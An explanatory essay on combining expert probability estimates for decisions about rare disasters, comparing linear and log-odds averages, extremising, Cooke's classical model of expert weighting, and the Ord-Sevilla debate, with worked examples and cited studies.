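In the running example, the effect is small. The programme might fail to avert a loss because the hazard never arises or because it arises and the programme doesn't work. Splitting failure into these two outcomes raises the pooled chance of success from 0.093% to 0.101%, and the expected benefit from $9.3 million to $10.1 million, so the funder should still refuse. But anyone who uses this method should choose the list of outcomes before seeing the estimates, because otherwise they could choose a list that pushes the answer up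 or down.

### Which is more accurate

Many people regard this as an empirical question. The forecaster Simon M compared the rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where the typical question had 78 forecasters. He used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over the questions. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. He also used the log score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Lower is better on both scores.

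| Rule | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier score, unweighted | Log score, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds average | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.380 |
| Linear average | 0.122 | 0.138 | 0.392 |

The log-odds average did better on every measure, but giving recent forecasts more weight helped each rule by more than switching from the linear to the log-odds average did. The log-odds average's lead on the Brier score is surprising, because in theory the linear average should do better on that score. Eric Neyman, who studies how to combine forecasts, gives an example with one expert at 10% and another at 50%. Reporting the linear average, 30%, improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 compared with picking an expert at random, whether or not the event happens, and this is the largest improvement any forecast can guarantee.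 For the log score, the log-odds average, 25%, guarantees the largest improvement.

The log-odds average may have done better because it is usually closer to 0% or 100%. Metaculus forecasters used to be underconfident, so any rule that made their combined forecasts more extreme would have helped. In a follow-up on Metaculus data, both averages were extremised, meaning pushed towards 0% or 100%, by whatever amount worked best in hindsight. They then had the same Brier score, and the log-odds average had a slightly better log score.

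Other tests have had mixed results. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that the log-odds average beat the linear average and the median on forecasts from 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical questions. But in David Seaver's 1978 experiment, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, the log-odds and linear averages did about equally well.

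The largest recent test uses language models instead of people. Peng and colleagues took 70 models' forecasts from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and sorted the models into 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 questions in common. They then combined 1,121 pairs of models, leaving out the best one in each group. With equal weights, the linear average did at least as well as both members in 66% of pairs, and the log-odds average in 61%. But the log-odds average came within 5% of the best model's Brier score in 33% of pairs, compared with 31% for the linear average.

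When Peng and colleagues fitted the weights to past questions, they found a much larger gap. The linear rule matched or beat the group's best model in 28% of pairs, and the log-odds rule in only 7%. But this is weak evidence about averaging itself, because the fitted weights didn't have to add up to 1, so each rule could also scale all its forecasts up or down.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a smaller comparison of methods for averaging repeated forecasts by the same system. The log-odds average didn't consistently win there either, but it is less affected when one run breaks down and returns 50%. If four runs forecast 95% and a fifth fails this way, the linear average drops by nine percentage points and the log-odds average by only about four.

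### Why these tests say little about rare disasters

Seaver's participants gave probabilities between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two averages seldom differ much. In a simulation with ten forecasts per question, the averages were usually within three percentage points of each other when the forecasts lay between 10% and 90%. The gap reached 18 points when the forecasts ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%. Simon M's program recorded forecasts in whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so his comparison included no estimates anywhere near as low as 0.02%.

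Such an estimate would hardly affect the Brier score anyway. If the true chance is 0.02%, someone who always forecasts 2% worsens their expected score by the square of the difference, which is about 0.0004. On Metaculus, the two averages' Brier scores differed by 15 times as much. Yet in the running example, mistaking 0.02% for 2% means valuing a $2 million benefit at $200 million. The log score is more sensitive, but using it still requires events to count. Among 847 questions on which the true chance was 0.68%, about six events would happen. If the true chance was 0.093%, there would probably be one or none. To tell the two averages apart, researchers would need hundreds of resolved questions about similarly unlikely events, and nobody has that many for catastrophes.

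A test that only counts correct yes-or-no predictions would not help choose between the two averages. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, prove that with two equally weighted estimates, the linear and log-odds averages are above 50% in exactly the same cases. But one average can be above the funder's threshold of 0.2% while the other is below it.

The funder therefore has to choose a rule mainly by considering how the experts reached their estimates. The log-odds average does better on ordinary questions, which is some evidence for using it, since it suggests that experts with extreme views often know something the others don't. But that may not be true when the extreme estimate is one in 5,000 and nobody has checked how accurate such estimates are.

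### Rival models and considered views

Both sides agree that the linear average is correct when the estimates come from rival models, exactly one of which is right. Tammet and colleagues give the example of an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". A claim has a 30% chance of being true if the question means the English city and an 80% chance if it means the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the overall chance is 55%. Ord and colleagues' formula for an argument that may be flawed has the same form. Defenders of the log-odds average would use the linear average to combine, for example, a forecast of AI progress that assumes today's methods with one that assumes scientists will copy the human brain.

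They prefer the log-odds average for experts who have each weighed everything and reached an overall view. They argue that such an expert wouldn't give an extreme figure without a good reason, and that the linear average doesn't reflect that reason. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the linear average is about 5%. If the second expert says 0.01% instead, the linear average is still about 5%, but the log-odds average falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

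A commenter on Mennen's post built a simulation in which this is right. All the experts follow the same stream of news but stop at different times, and nobody knows who stopped last. Experts who stop later know more and tend to make more extreme forecasts, so a rule that gives extreme forecasts more influence does better. Mennen called the reasons compelling, although the commenter admitted that one can always invent a toy example that favors a given rule.

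Mennen replied to the general argument with a case in which the extreme figure comes from the person who knows less. Someone is about to flip a coin 20 times. One expert gives a particular sequence of heads and tails a chance of about one in a million, as anyone would for a fair coin. The other gives it 10%, and presumably has a reason for such a surprising claim. The linear average is 5%, but the log-odds average is only about 0.03%. Someone may likewise give a new hazard a very low probability by default, before looking into it.

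Other commenters showed that the numbers alone can't tell you which average to use. Suppose nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The linear average is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain when it is almost certainly a waste of money. Now suppose the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess one in 100 million from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up, finds that every known variant of the Covid-19 virus contains it, and says one in ten. The ten estimates are the same as in the lottery example, but here the tenth person's estimate is the one to trust.

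The linear average can also be nearly right when nobody's model is wrong. Suppose two analysts each examine 1,000 different past cases, and one finds 20 disasters while the other finds none. If both began by treating every possible disaster rate as equally likely, they would now put the chance of disaster in the next case at 2.1% and 0.1%. Someone who began the same way and saw all 2,000 cases would put it at 1.05%. The linear average of the two estimates is 1.10%, and the log-odds average is 0.46%. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain that when people estimate a frequency from separate samples of the same large size, the linear average of their predictions closely matches the prediction from the combined data.

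The case for averaging the log-odds of considered views is less precise. Tammet and colleagues find that this average gives exactly the right probability when, for example, two people have independent evidence, start from even odds, and each report twice the log-odds that their evidence justifies. Few funders could know that their experts meet such conditions.

The funder's 2% is an inside view, produced by one model. If the experts' figures are also inside views, all three come from rival models, and the linear average fits as long as the weights reflect how likely each model is to be right. But an expert who has studied the funder's model has already taken it into account. If Expert B thought that model had a 5% chance of being right, B's overall estimate would be at least 5% of 2%, or 0.1%. An overall estimate of 0.02% means that B gives the model at most a 1% chance of being right, so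 the funder should ask whether B believes that before choosing either average.

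## Weighting experts and allowing for shared information

Someone shuffles a jack, a queen and a king, and deals one card each to Priya, Tom and Rosa. The highest card wins. Priya and Tom look at their own cards, and each privately tells you the chance that Rosa will win. They both say 50%. Either of them would have said zero if they had the king, so Rosa must have it and is certain to win.

Any weighted average of 50% and 50% is 50%. Suppose Priya and Tom were instead predicting the toss of a fair coin. They would again both say 50%, and this time 50% would be right. Any formula that uses only their two numbers, whether or not it is an average, has to give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

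Sometimes you can't learn anything from experts' probabilities even if you know the set-up. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, describe two experts who each see a random bit, 0 or 1. The event happens only if the bits differ. Each expert says 50% whichever bit they see, although the two bits together settle the question. The only way to get the answer from the experts is to ask what they saw.

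More ordinary cases have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose three forecasters all started at 50% and now all say 70%. If each has separate evidence, the calculation used for Carmen's marbles gives combined odds of (7/3)³, or 343 to 27, which is a probability of 92.7%. If they all read the same article, there is only one piece of evidence, and the combined probability is 70%.

| How three reports of 70% arose | Combined probability |
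|---|---|
| Separate evidence, all started at 50% | 92.7% |
| Two read the same article and the third had separate evidence, all started at 50% | 84.5% |
| All three read the same article | 70% |
| Separate evidence, all started at 90% | 13.6% |

In the last row, each forecaster found evidence against the event, and the three pieces of evidence together make it unlikely.

### Treating each report as data

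Bayes' rule can handle all of these cases:

odds after the reports = odds before × P(these reports if the event will happen) ÷ P(these reports if it won't).

In the card game, Priya and Tom both say 50% whenever Rosa has the king. If she doesn't, one of them has it and says 0%. So if both say 50%, Rosa will win.

The funder could use Expert B's track record to decide how far B's 0.1% estimate for the hazard should lower its own 10%, rather than averaging B's figure with other estimates. Suppose that B has assessed many hazards, and gave a figure this low for 5% of those that later arose and 50% of those that didn't. An estimate this low is then ten times as likely if the hazard won't arise as if it will. If the funder's 10% rests on separate evidence, the odds of the hazard fall from 1:9 to 1:90, a probability of 1.1%. With a 20% chance that the programme works, the chance that the money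 averts the loss is 0.22%, just above break-even.

With one expert, the funder needs only two numbers about past reports, but with several, the funder also needs to know how the experts' reports are correlated. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024) illustrates this with medical tests. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test is ten times as likely to be positive for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't. A positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. If a second test is just as good and its errors are independent, a second positive raises the probability to about 9%. If the second test is wrong whenever the first is, the probability stays at about 1%.

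To combine five such tests without assuming anything about their errors, a doctor would need to know how common each of the 32 possible sets of results is among people with the disease and among people without it. That requires 62 separate numbers, compared with ten if the errors are independent. With ten tests, the doctor would need 2,046 numbers without that assumption.

Experts are harder to model than tests, since they can report any probability and few of them have answered many of the same questions. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) notes that complex models need more data than human experts usually supply, and that the prevailing wisdom favours simple averages. Two common shortcuts are to adjust the average to allow for the experts' separate evidence, and to give more weight to experts who have done well on questions with known answers.

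### Extremising

The usual way to extremise a pooled probability is to raise its odds to a power above 1. If p is the pooled probability and a is the power, the new probability is

pᵃ ÷ [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ].

Raising the odds to the power a = 2.5 turns a probability of 70% into 89%. For the three forecasters who started at 50%, the right power is 3 if their evidence is entirely separate and 1 if it is identical. The power is therefore a single number used in place of a full description of how their evidence overlaps.

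Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two reasons why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. The first is that random errors can't be symmetrical near the ends of the scale. If the right figure is 99%, a forecaster can be too high by at most one percentage point but too low by many, so the mean falls below 99%. This doesn't affect the median, but the second reason applies to both the mean and the median. Forecasters know that they lack some relevant information, so they sensibly keep their estimates closer to 50% than their own evidence would suggest. But different forecasters lack different information, so the group as a whole has more than any one member. If each forecaster has multiplied their log-odds by some fraction c out of caution, raising the pooled odds to the power 1/c undoes this.

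Baron and colleagues tested this on forecasts of international events from a study of about 2,000 people, using 80 questions with two possible outcomes. On each question, they divided the forecasters by self-rated expertise and found the power that gave the best Brier score.

| Forecasters and type of average | Best power | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
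| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits their explanation. The median needed less correction than the mean, and the experts, who presumably felt less ignorant, needed less than the others. After extremising, the less expert group did slightly better than the more expert one. But Baron and colleagues chose each power after seeing the outcomes, so we should expect smaller improvements on new questions. They later found cases in which the best power was below 1, presumably because the forecasters had been much too confident.

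Satopää and colleagues also extremised the log-odds average in their study of geopolitical forecasts, and their method beat several widely used rules. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) develops the theory behind such results by tracing differences between forecasts to differences in what people know and how they use it.

On Metaculus, though, a power of 2.5 didn't help. Across 899 resolved questions, the best power in hindsight was only about 1.5. This is probably because Metaculus forecasters can usually see the community's forecast and read each other's comments. They have already allowed for much of what the others know, so a large correction counts the same information twice.

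### Choosing the power in advance

Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a correction that a decision-maker could justify without fitting it to past results. In their setup, someone chooses a pooling rule, and an adversary then chooses what each expert knows to make the rule do as badly as possible. No rule is useful if the adversary can choose anything, because it can choose cases like the two random bits. They therefore assume diminishing returns, meaning roughly that an expert's information adds less the more you already have from other experts. The card game breaks this assumption, because each player's card is much more informative when you know the other's.

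One way to measure a rule for combining experts' estimates is to compare it with the estimate of someone who knows everything the experts know. That person's estimate improves on the starting estimate by some amount, and the rule is judged by how much of that improvement it is guaranteed to achieve.

| Number of experts | Trust one at random | Simple average | Extremised average |
|---|---|---|---|
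| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

These are worst cases, so they shrink as the number of experts grows, which gives the adversary more ways to scatter the information. An average usually does better.

The extremised average in the last column is the experts' linear average moved further from the prior, which is the estimate people would have had before hearing any experts. In one of Neyman and Roughgarden's examples, the American economy has historically grown by 3% a year, and three models forecast growth of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. Their average is 1.3%, which is 1.7 points below the prior. For three experts, the best factor to multiply this gap by is about 1.42, which puts the extremised forecast 2.4 points below the prior, at about 0.6%.

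The factor is 1.29 for two experts and rises towards the square root of 3 (about 1.73) as the number of experts grows. It levels off because the rule has to work whether the experts have separate information, which justifies a large correction, or all know the same thing, which justifies none.

The theorem covers linear averages of quantities like growth rates, but a similar factor also improved the log-odds average on the 899 Metaculus questions. Moving the average away from 50% improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111, about as much as the best power chosen in hindsight. Moving it away from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved "yes", improved the score to 0.106. Nobody could have known that share exactly beforehand, but the result suggests that the choice of starting point matters.

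The starting probability matters far more for rare events. The usual formula for extremising moves estimates away from 50%, but nobody begins by assuming that a $20 million programme has an even chance of averting a $10 billion loss. Raising the odds to the power of 2.5 would turn the funder's log-odds average of 0.093% into about one in 37 million, and the expected benefit would fall from $9.3 million to about $270. Using the factor of 1.42 for three experts gives a less absurd result, but the answer then depends on the prior.

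| Prior chance that the money averts the loss | Extremised log-odds average | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005% | $0.5 million |
| 1% | 0.035% | $3.5 million |
| 0.01% | 0.24% | $24 million |
| 0.001% | 0.61% | $61 million |

If such programmes typically have a 1% chance of averting the loss, the average of the three estimates is below the typical chance, and extremising lowers the average further. If the typical chance is 0.01%, the average is above it, and extremising raises the average above break-even. A funder who can't estimate the typical chance shouldn't extremise.

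### Cooke's classical model

The other shortcut is to test the experts. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for this in the 1980s that he calls the classical model. Engineers and scientists have since used it to study nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

An analyst asks each expert about uncertain quantities from the expert's own field, including some whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, with misses equally likely above and below. For a perfectly calibrated expert answering 20 questions, on average one true value would fall below the range, nine between the bottom of the range and the median, nine between the median and the top, and one above the range.

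The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If 20 true values fall evenly across an expert's four intervals, half are outside the expert's ranges, and the score is about one in 7,000. A separate score for informativeness rewards narrow ranges. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the two scores are combined into the expert's weight. Calibration scores vary so much that an expert can't make up for a very bad one by giving narrow ranges. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions.

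Many experts do badly on this test. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of the same studies.

That comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weights. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method does on new questions and whether it rewards experts for reporting their true beliefs. Cooke (2008) agreed that performance on new questions was the most important issue, and said he routinely tested the results by removing one question at a time.

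Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) later ran a stronger test in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. They set the weights using 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. They were slightly less well calibrated but gave narrower ranges.

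The weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, analysts calculated weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the set. Cooke and colleagues concede that their test supports the method in general but not any particular weights.

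They also tested whether some experts are really better than others by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were luck, the shuffled panels should show equally large differences. The real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies by luck alone, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues conclude that equal weighting is a mistake. Their result is good evidence that experts differ, but weights based on a dozen questions could still be too noisy to improve on equal ones, so the test on new questions is more relevant. Neither test can show that an expert who does well on questions with known answers will also do well on the question the decision depends on.

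The method also takes a lot of work. Someone has to find suitable questions, interview the experts and understand the statistics. Baron and colleagues also improved the average by using experts' ratings of their own expertise on each question to set the weights, and these ratings are much easier to collect.

Cooke's scores are for estimates of quantities. For yes-or-no events, Neyman and Roughgarden's *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* gives a procedure for learning the weights in a log-odds average from experts' past forecasts. As the number of questions grows, the procedure's average shortfall compared with the best fixed weights shrinks towards zero. This result requires experts who are at least roughly calibrated, because one expert who gives a tiny probability to something that happens can make the average badly wrong. A funder facing a single unprecedented hazard has neither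 a long series of questions nor any assurance that the experts are calibrated.

### Why averages of best guesses may not settle down

Cooke's data also show a problem with asking experts only for a best guess. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the true number was 200. When the analysts instead averaged the experts' whole distributions and took the median, they got close to 200, whether they weighted the experts equally or by performance.

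*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) argues that the errors in best guesses have fat tails, so enormous errors are common enough to dominate an average. The average of most measurements, such as people's heights, settles down as you add more. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) shows how this can fail by drawing random numbers between 0 and 1 and dividing 1 by each. Most of the results are small, but about one in 1,000 is above 1,000, and about one in a million is above a million. However many results you average, a larger one eventually pulls the average up again.

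In 40 panels with 698 experts, the errors behaved in much the same way, and larger panels tended to have larger average errors because each added expert was another chance for a wild guess. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* reports the same kind of tails in 73 other data sets, with more than 169,000 estimates.

How much combining distributions helps depends on how you measure error. Across the 49 studies, the average error was about 1,472 times the true value when analysts averaged the experts' medians, 3.8 times when they combined the distributions with equal weights, and 2.2 times when they used performance weights. A few very large errors account for most of the first figure. On a measure that limits their influence, averaging medians gave errors only 1.46 times as large as equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times as large as performance-weighted ones. So most of the typical improvement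 came from asking for distributions, and relatively little came from performance weighting.

Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how far one expert can move their average. The funder's calculation also needs the size of the loss, which has no such limit. If ten experts each give a single figure for the damage, one careless guess of $10 trillion adds $1 trillion to the average and makes almost any programme look worthwhile. The funder should instead ask each expert for the chance that the loss exceeds $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, and average the answers at each level.

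### Forecasters' records on AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included questions about AI for subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI, the experts had on average given a 24.6% chance to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. On one of them, the experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

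In 2026, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is some evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. The results on the four questions are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because faster AI progress in general would have raised all of them, just as one article influenced all three forecasters who read it.

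A good record of forecasting AI progress is only weak evidence that someone can forecast catastrophe accurately. A catastrophe requires a capable system to cause serious harm or be misused, and safeguards to fail. Someone can forecast benchmark scores well and still misjudge how likely those events are. Faster progress might bring dangers sooner, but it might also improve the defences.

Catastrophe forecasts are also very hard to test directly. The funder gives the hazard a 10% chance and Expert B gives it 0.1%. If it doesn't arise, that is only weak evidence for B's figure, because the funder gave that outcome a 90% chance and B gave it 99.9%. About 22 similar hazards would have to fail to arise before the evidence favoured B's figure by ten to one.

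Skill at forecasting AI progress is even weaker evidence that someone can judge whether a safety measure works. Suppose Expert A has an excellent record on AI benchmarks, so the funder gives A's overall estimate 95% of the weight in a linear average. The chance that the money averts the loss falls to about 0.12%, and the funder refuses to pay. A actually thinks the hazard is more likely than the funder thinks it is, so the refusal comes entirely from A's estimate that the programme has a 0.1% chance of working. A's record on benchmarks didn't test A's ability to make that estimate. The funder should instead ask A to predict the results of independent trials of similar safety programmes, and weight that estimate according to how accurate the predictions are.

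## Which average the payoff calls for

Even with good weights, the funder has to choose a formula. With equal weights, the linear average of the three estimates is above break-even and the log-odds average is below it. The earlier comparison of the two rules was mainly about how the experts reached their figures, but the choice also depends on what the funder will use the average for. The best average for deciding on a single payment can be badly wrong for estimating how long something will last.

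### Averaging the experts' values

Suppose exactly one of n experts is right, and the funder gives expert i a chance wᵢ of being that one. If averting the loss is worth V, the programme is worth Vpᵢ when expert i is right. Its expected value is therefore

w₁(Vp₁) + w₂(Vp₂) + … + wₙ(Vpₙ)

= V(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ).

The first line averages the experts' expected values, and the second multiplies V by the linear average of their probabilities. The two methods always give the same result. Subtracting the cost doesn't change this, because the cost is the same whoever is right. In the running example, the programme is worth $200 million on the funder's figures and $2 million on each of the two experts'. Those three values average $68 million, which is also the average probability, 0.68%, multiplied by $10 billion.

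This argument holds only if one expert is right and the others are wrong, and the value is proportional to the probability. In objecting to a recommendation that people normally average log-odds, Toby Ord gave one case in which the value is proportional to the probability and another in which it isn't.

In the first case, you choose between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with probability p and nothing otherwise. One expert puts p at 10% and the other at 0.1%.

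| Rule, with equal weights | Combined probability | Value of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 5.05% | 25.25 | The gamble |
| Log-odds average | 1.04% | 5.2 | The sure 10 |

The gamble is worth 50 if the first expert is right and 0.5 if the second is. Compared with the sure 10, taking it gains 40 or loses 9.5, which is a good bet if the experts are equally likely to be right. Ord concluded that the linear average does better here.

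He then supposed that the second expert had said one in a billion. The linear average barely changes, and the gamble is still worth about 25. The log-odds average falls to about one in 95,000, and at that probability the sure 10 would look better even if the prize were 500,000. Ord thought this was crazy, because if one of two experts gives you a 10% chance of winning 500,000, you should give up a sure 10 for it, however low the other's estimate is.

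A commenter objected that a well-calibrated forecaster would almost never report such a tiny chance without knowing something decisive. Ord replied that scientists often report a figure like 10⁻¹² simply because their model produced it, the mistake that he, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had warned about. Both could be right about different experts. An expert's estimate should override a 10% guess if the expert has seen the winning ticket, but not if the expert has only done a calculation.

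### When value isn't proportional to probability

In Ord's second case, one expert puts an institution's annual risk of failure at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and a decision's value is proportional to how long the institution lasts. If the annual risk is constant at p, the expected life is 1/p years.

The linear average of 5.05% gives an expected life of 19.8 years. The log-odds average gives about 96 years (Ord rounds the risk to 1% and the life to 100 years). Ord thought this was better than the linear average, but he preferred to calculate the expected life under each expert's estimate and average the results, which gives (10 + 1,000) ÷ 2, or 505 years. A constant annual risk of 1/505, or 0.198%, would give the same expected life. This risk is the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. The low estimate dominates this decision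 because it gives the larger expected value, as the high estimate did in the gamble.

Both cases follow the same rule. If the value is f(p), the average that leads to the right decision is

f⁻¹[w₁f(p₁) + w₂f(p₂) + … + wₙf(pₙ)],

where f⁻¹ turns a value back into the probability that would produce it. You work out the value under each expert, average the values, and find the single probability that would have given that average.

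| What the value is proportional to | f(p) | Matching average of 10% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure this year | p | 5.05% (linear average) |
| Chance of at least one failure in 20 years | 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ | 2.94% |
| Logarithm of the odds | log[p ÷ (1 − p)] | 1.04% (log-odds average) |
| Expected years until failure | 1/p | 0.198% (harmonic mean) |

The second row is a common case in safety work. The first expert's figures give an 87.8% chance of failure within 20 years and the second's give 2.0%, so the average is 44.9%. Averaging the annual risks first and then assuming 5.05% in every year would give 64.5%. The linear average is still the right rule for this decision, but it has to average the 20-year chances, because the value depends on them.

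The log-odds average matches a payoff that rises by the same amount whenever the odds double. With such a payoff, raising a chance from one in a million to two in a million is worth as much as raising it from a third to a half. Few decisions about preventing losses have a payoff like this.

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* similarly advised that, for quick estimates, you average on the scale of whatever you care about and then convert back. The commenter thought this favoured the linear average for bets and, often, the log-odds average for pure forecasting. The reply was that you should give the same probability under a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts, as you would use for a fair bet, so the two uses shouldn't need different answers.

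The funder can skip the conversion and decide by averaging the values under each estimate. This also avoids the temptation to reuse a figure like 0.198% for another purpose.

In Ord's most extreme example, two surveyors inspect a holiday rental. One gives it a 50% chance of collapsing each night, and the other gives it one chance in ten trillion. If they are equally likely to be right, the chance that it collapses tonight is 25%, and you shouldn't sleep there. But the expected number of nights before it collapses is about five trillion, almost entirely because of the second surveyor's estimate. The nightly risk that gives the right expected life would be a terrible guide to whether to stay tonight.

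### Learning from survival

Using a single annual risk of 5.05% gives the wrong expected life in Ord's second case. If the two experts are equally likely to be right, 5.05% is the correct chance of failure in the first year. But it is too high for later years, because each year of survival is evidence for the expert who said 0.1%.

The chance of surviving ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%, if the first expert is right, and 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%, if the second is. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the second expert after ten years is

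0.990 ÷ (0.990 + 0.349) = 74%,

and the risk for the next year is 26% of 10% plus 74% of 0.1%, or about 2.7%.

| Years survived | Weight on the 0.1% estimate | Risk in the next year | Chance of surviving this long | The same chance if the risk stayed at 5.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.05% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 74% | 2.7% | 67% | 60% |
| 20 | 89% | 1.2% | 55% | 35% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.15% | 48% | 7% |
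| 100 | 99.997% | 0.10% | 45% | 0.6% |

The institution has nearly an even chance of lasting a century, although its risk of failing in the first year is one in 20. It will probably either fail early or turn out to be the durable kind.

The same learning affects safety measures that a funder pays for every year. Vary the running example so that the hazard can arise in any year, the funder and Expert B are equally likely to be right about its annual probability (10% or 0.1%), and the programme costs $20 million for each year's protection. With a 20% chance of working, the programme pays for itself while the annual chance of the hazard is above 1%. The two estimates average 5.05%, so it is well worth buying at first. If the hazard has not arisen after about 22 years, the updated average falls below 1% and the funder should stop. A funder who never updated the average would keep paying indefinitely.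 For the same reason, a long contract at a fixed annual price is worth less than it would be if the risk stayed at 5.05%.

### Sevilla's replies

Jaime Sevilla, whose recommendation Ord was criticising, wasn't entirely persuaded by the prize case because he thought it assumed that only one expert was right. He accepted the linear average for rival models but suspected that the log-odds average was better for experts who had already weighed one another's arguments. He called this a poor argument, though, and said he had become much less confident of it.

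His point about the assumption is correct. The gamble is worth 500 times the best estimate of the chance of winning, whichever average supplies that estimate. If the log-odds average gave the better probability, the gamble would be worth 5.2 and the sure 10 would be the better choice. The proportional payoff alone doesn't favour the linear average. The result also depends on the premise that one expert is right, which for the funder is the more doubtful of the two premises.

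The premise can also fail because both surveyors are wrong. A commenter pointed out that no building on a rental site has a 50% chance of collapsing on a given night, and that one chance in ten trillion is absurd too. Since both surveyors must have made a mistake, the commenter would ignore them and use the ordinary rate at which such buildings collapse. This amounts to adding the base rate as a third model and giving it nearly all the weight. The linear average then gives a sensible answer, but only because someone noticed that the list of models was incomplete.

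Sevilla's other reply was that the best single probability shouldn't depend on how anyone plans to use it. Ideally it is the probability of the event given all the experts' reports, so the same reports should always lead to the same figure. Someone who wants to be cautious can act more cautiously on any probability.

This is true of any one event, and Ord's cases don't contradict it. The institution case involves many events, one for each year. The chance of failure is 5.05% in the first year and 2.7% in the eleventh, if the institution survives that long. These figures are right for every purpose. The harmonic mean, 0.198%, is the constant annual risk that would produce the same expected life, not the probability of failure in any particular year. So the matching averages in the table all summarize one set of beliefs, and they differ because each keeps the information needed for one kind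 of decision.

The log-odds average is harder to reconcile with Sevilla's principle. Averaging the log-odds of the experts' annual risks gives 1.04%, which implies an expected life of 96 years. But each expert's annual risk also implies a probability for every possible lifetime. Taking the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each lifetime, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives a constant annual risk of about 5.2% and an expected life of 19 years. Sevilla noticed a version of this and counted it as a strong argument against the geometric mean.

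It also bothered him that the linear average of two constant-risk forecasts isn't a constant-risk forecast. Alex Mennen answered that it shouldn't be, because the passing years give evidence about which risk is the true one. In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, Sevilla concedes that no current method gives consistent answers when people convert probabilities to annual ones. He still recommends the log-odds average as a default, with an exception for rival models.

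A commenter there tested that advice on estimates of extinction risk that differed by many orders of magnitude. The estimates came from fitting different statistical distributions to the same data, and the commenter had used their median. Sevilla saw the appeal of the median but thought the mean was more appropriate. The estimates differed because one distribution might have a fat tail, which would make enormous disasters much more likely than the others implied, and he thought the priority was to rule that out. He would report both figures. The commenter kept the median, and neither had data that could settle the question.

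Ord and Sevilla nearly agreed on what a single number leaves out. Ord said an ideal method would use the whole spread of estimates. Sevilla thought the spread matters when the decision-maker can still learn more, because it indicates how far new information might move the estimate.

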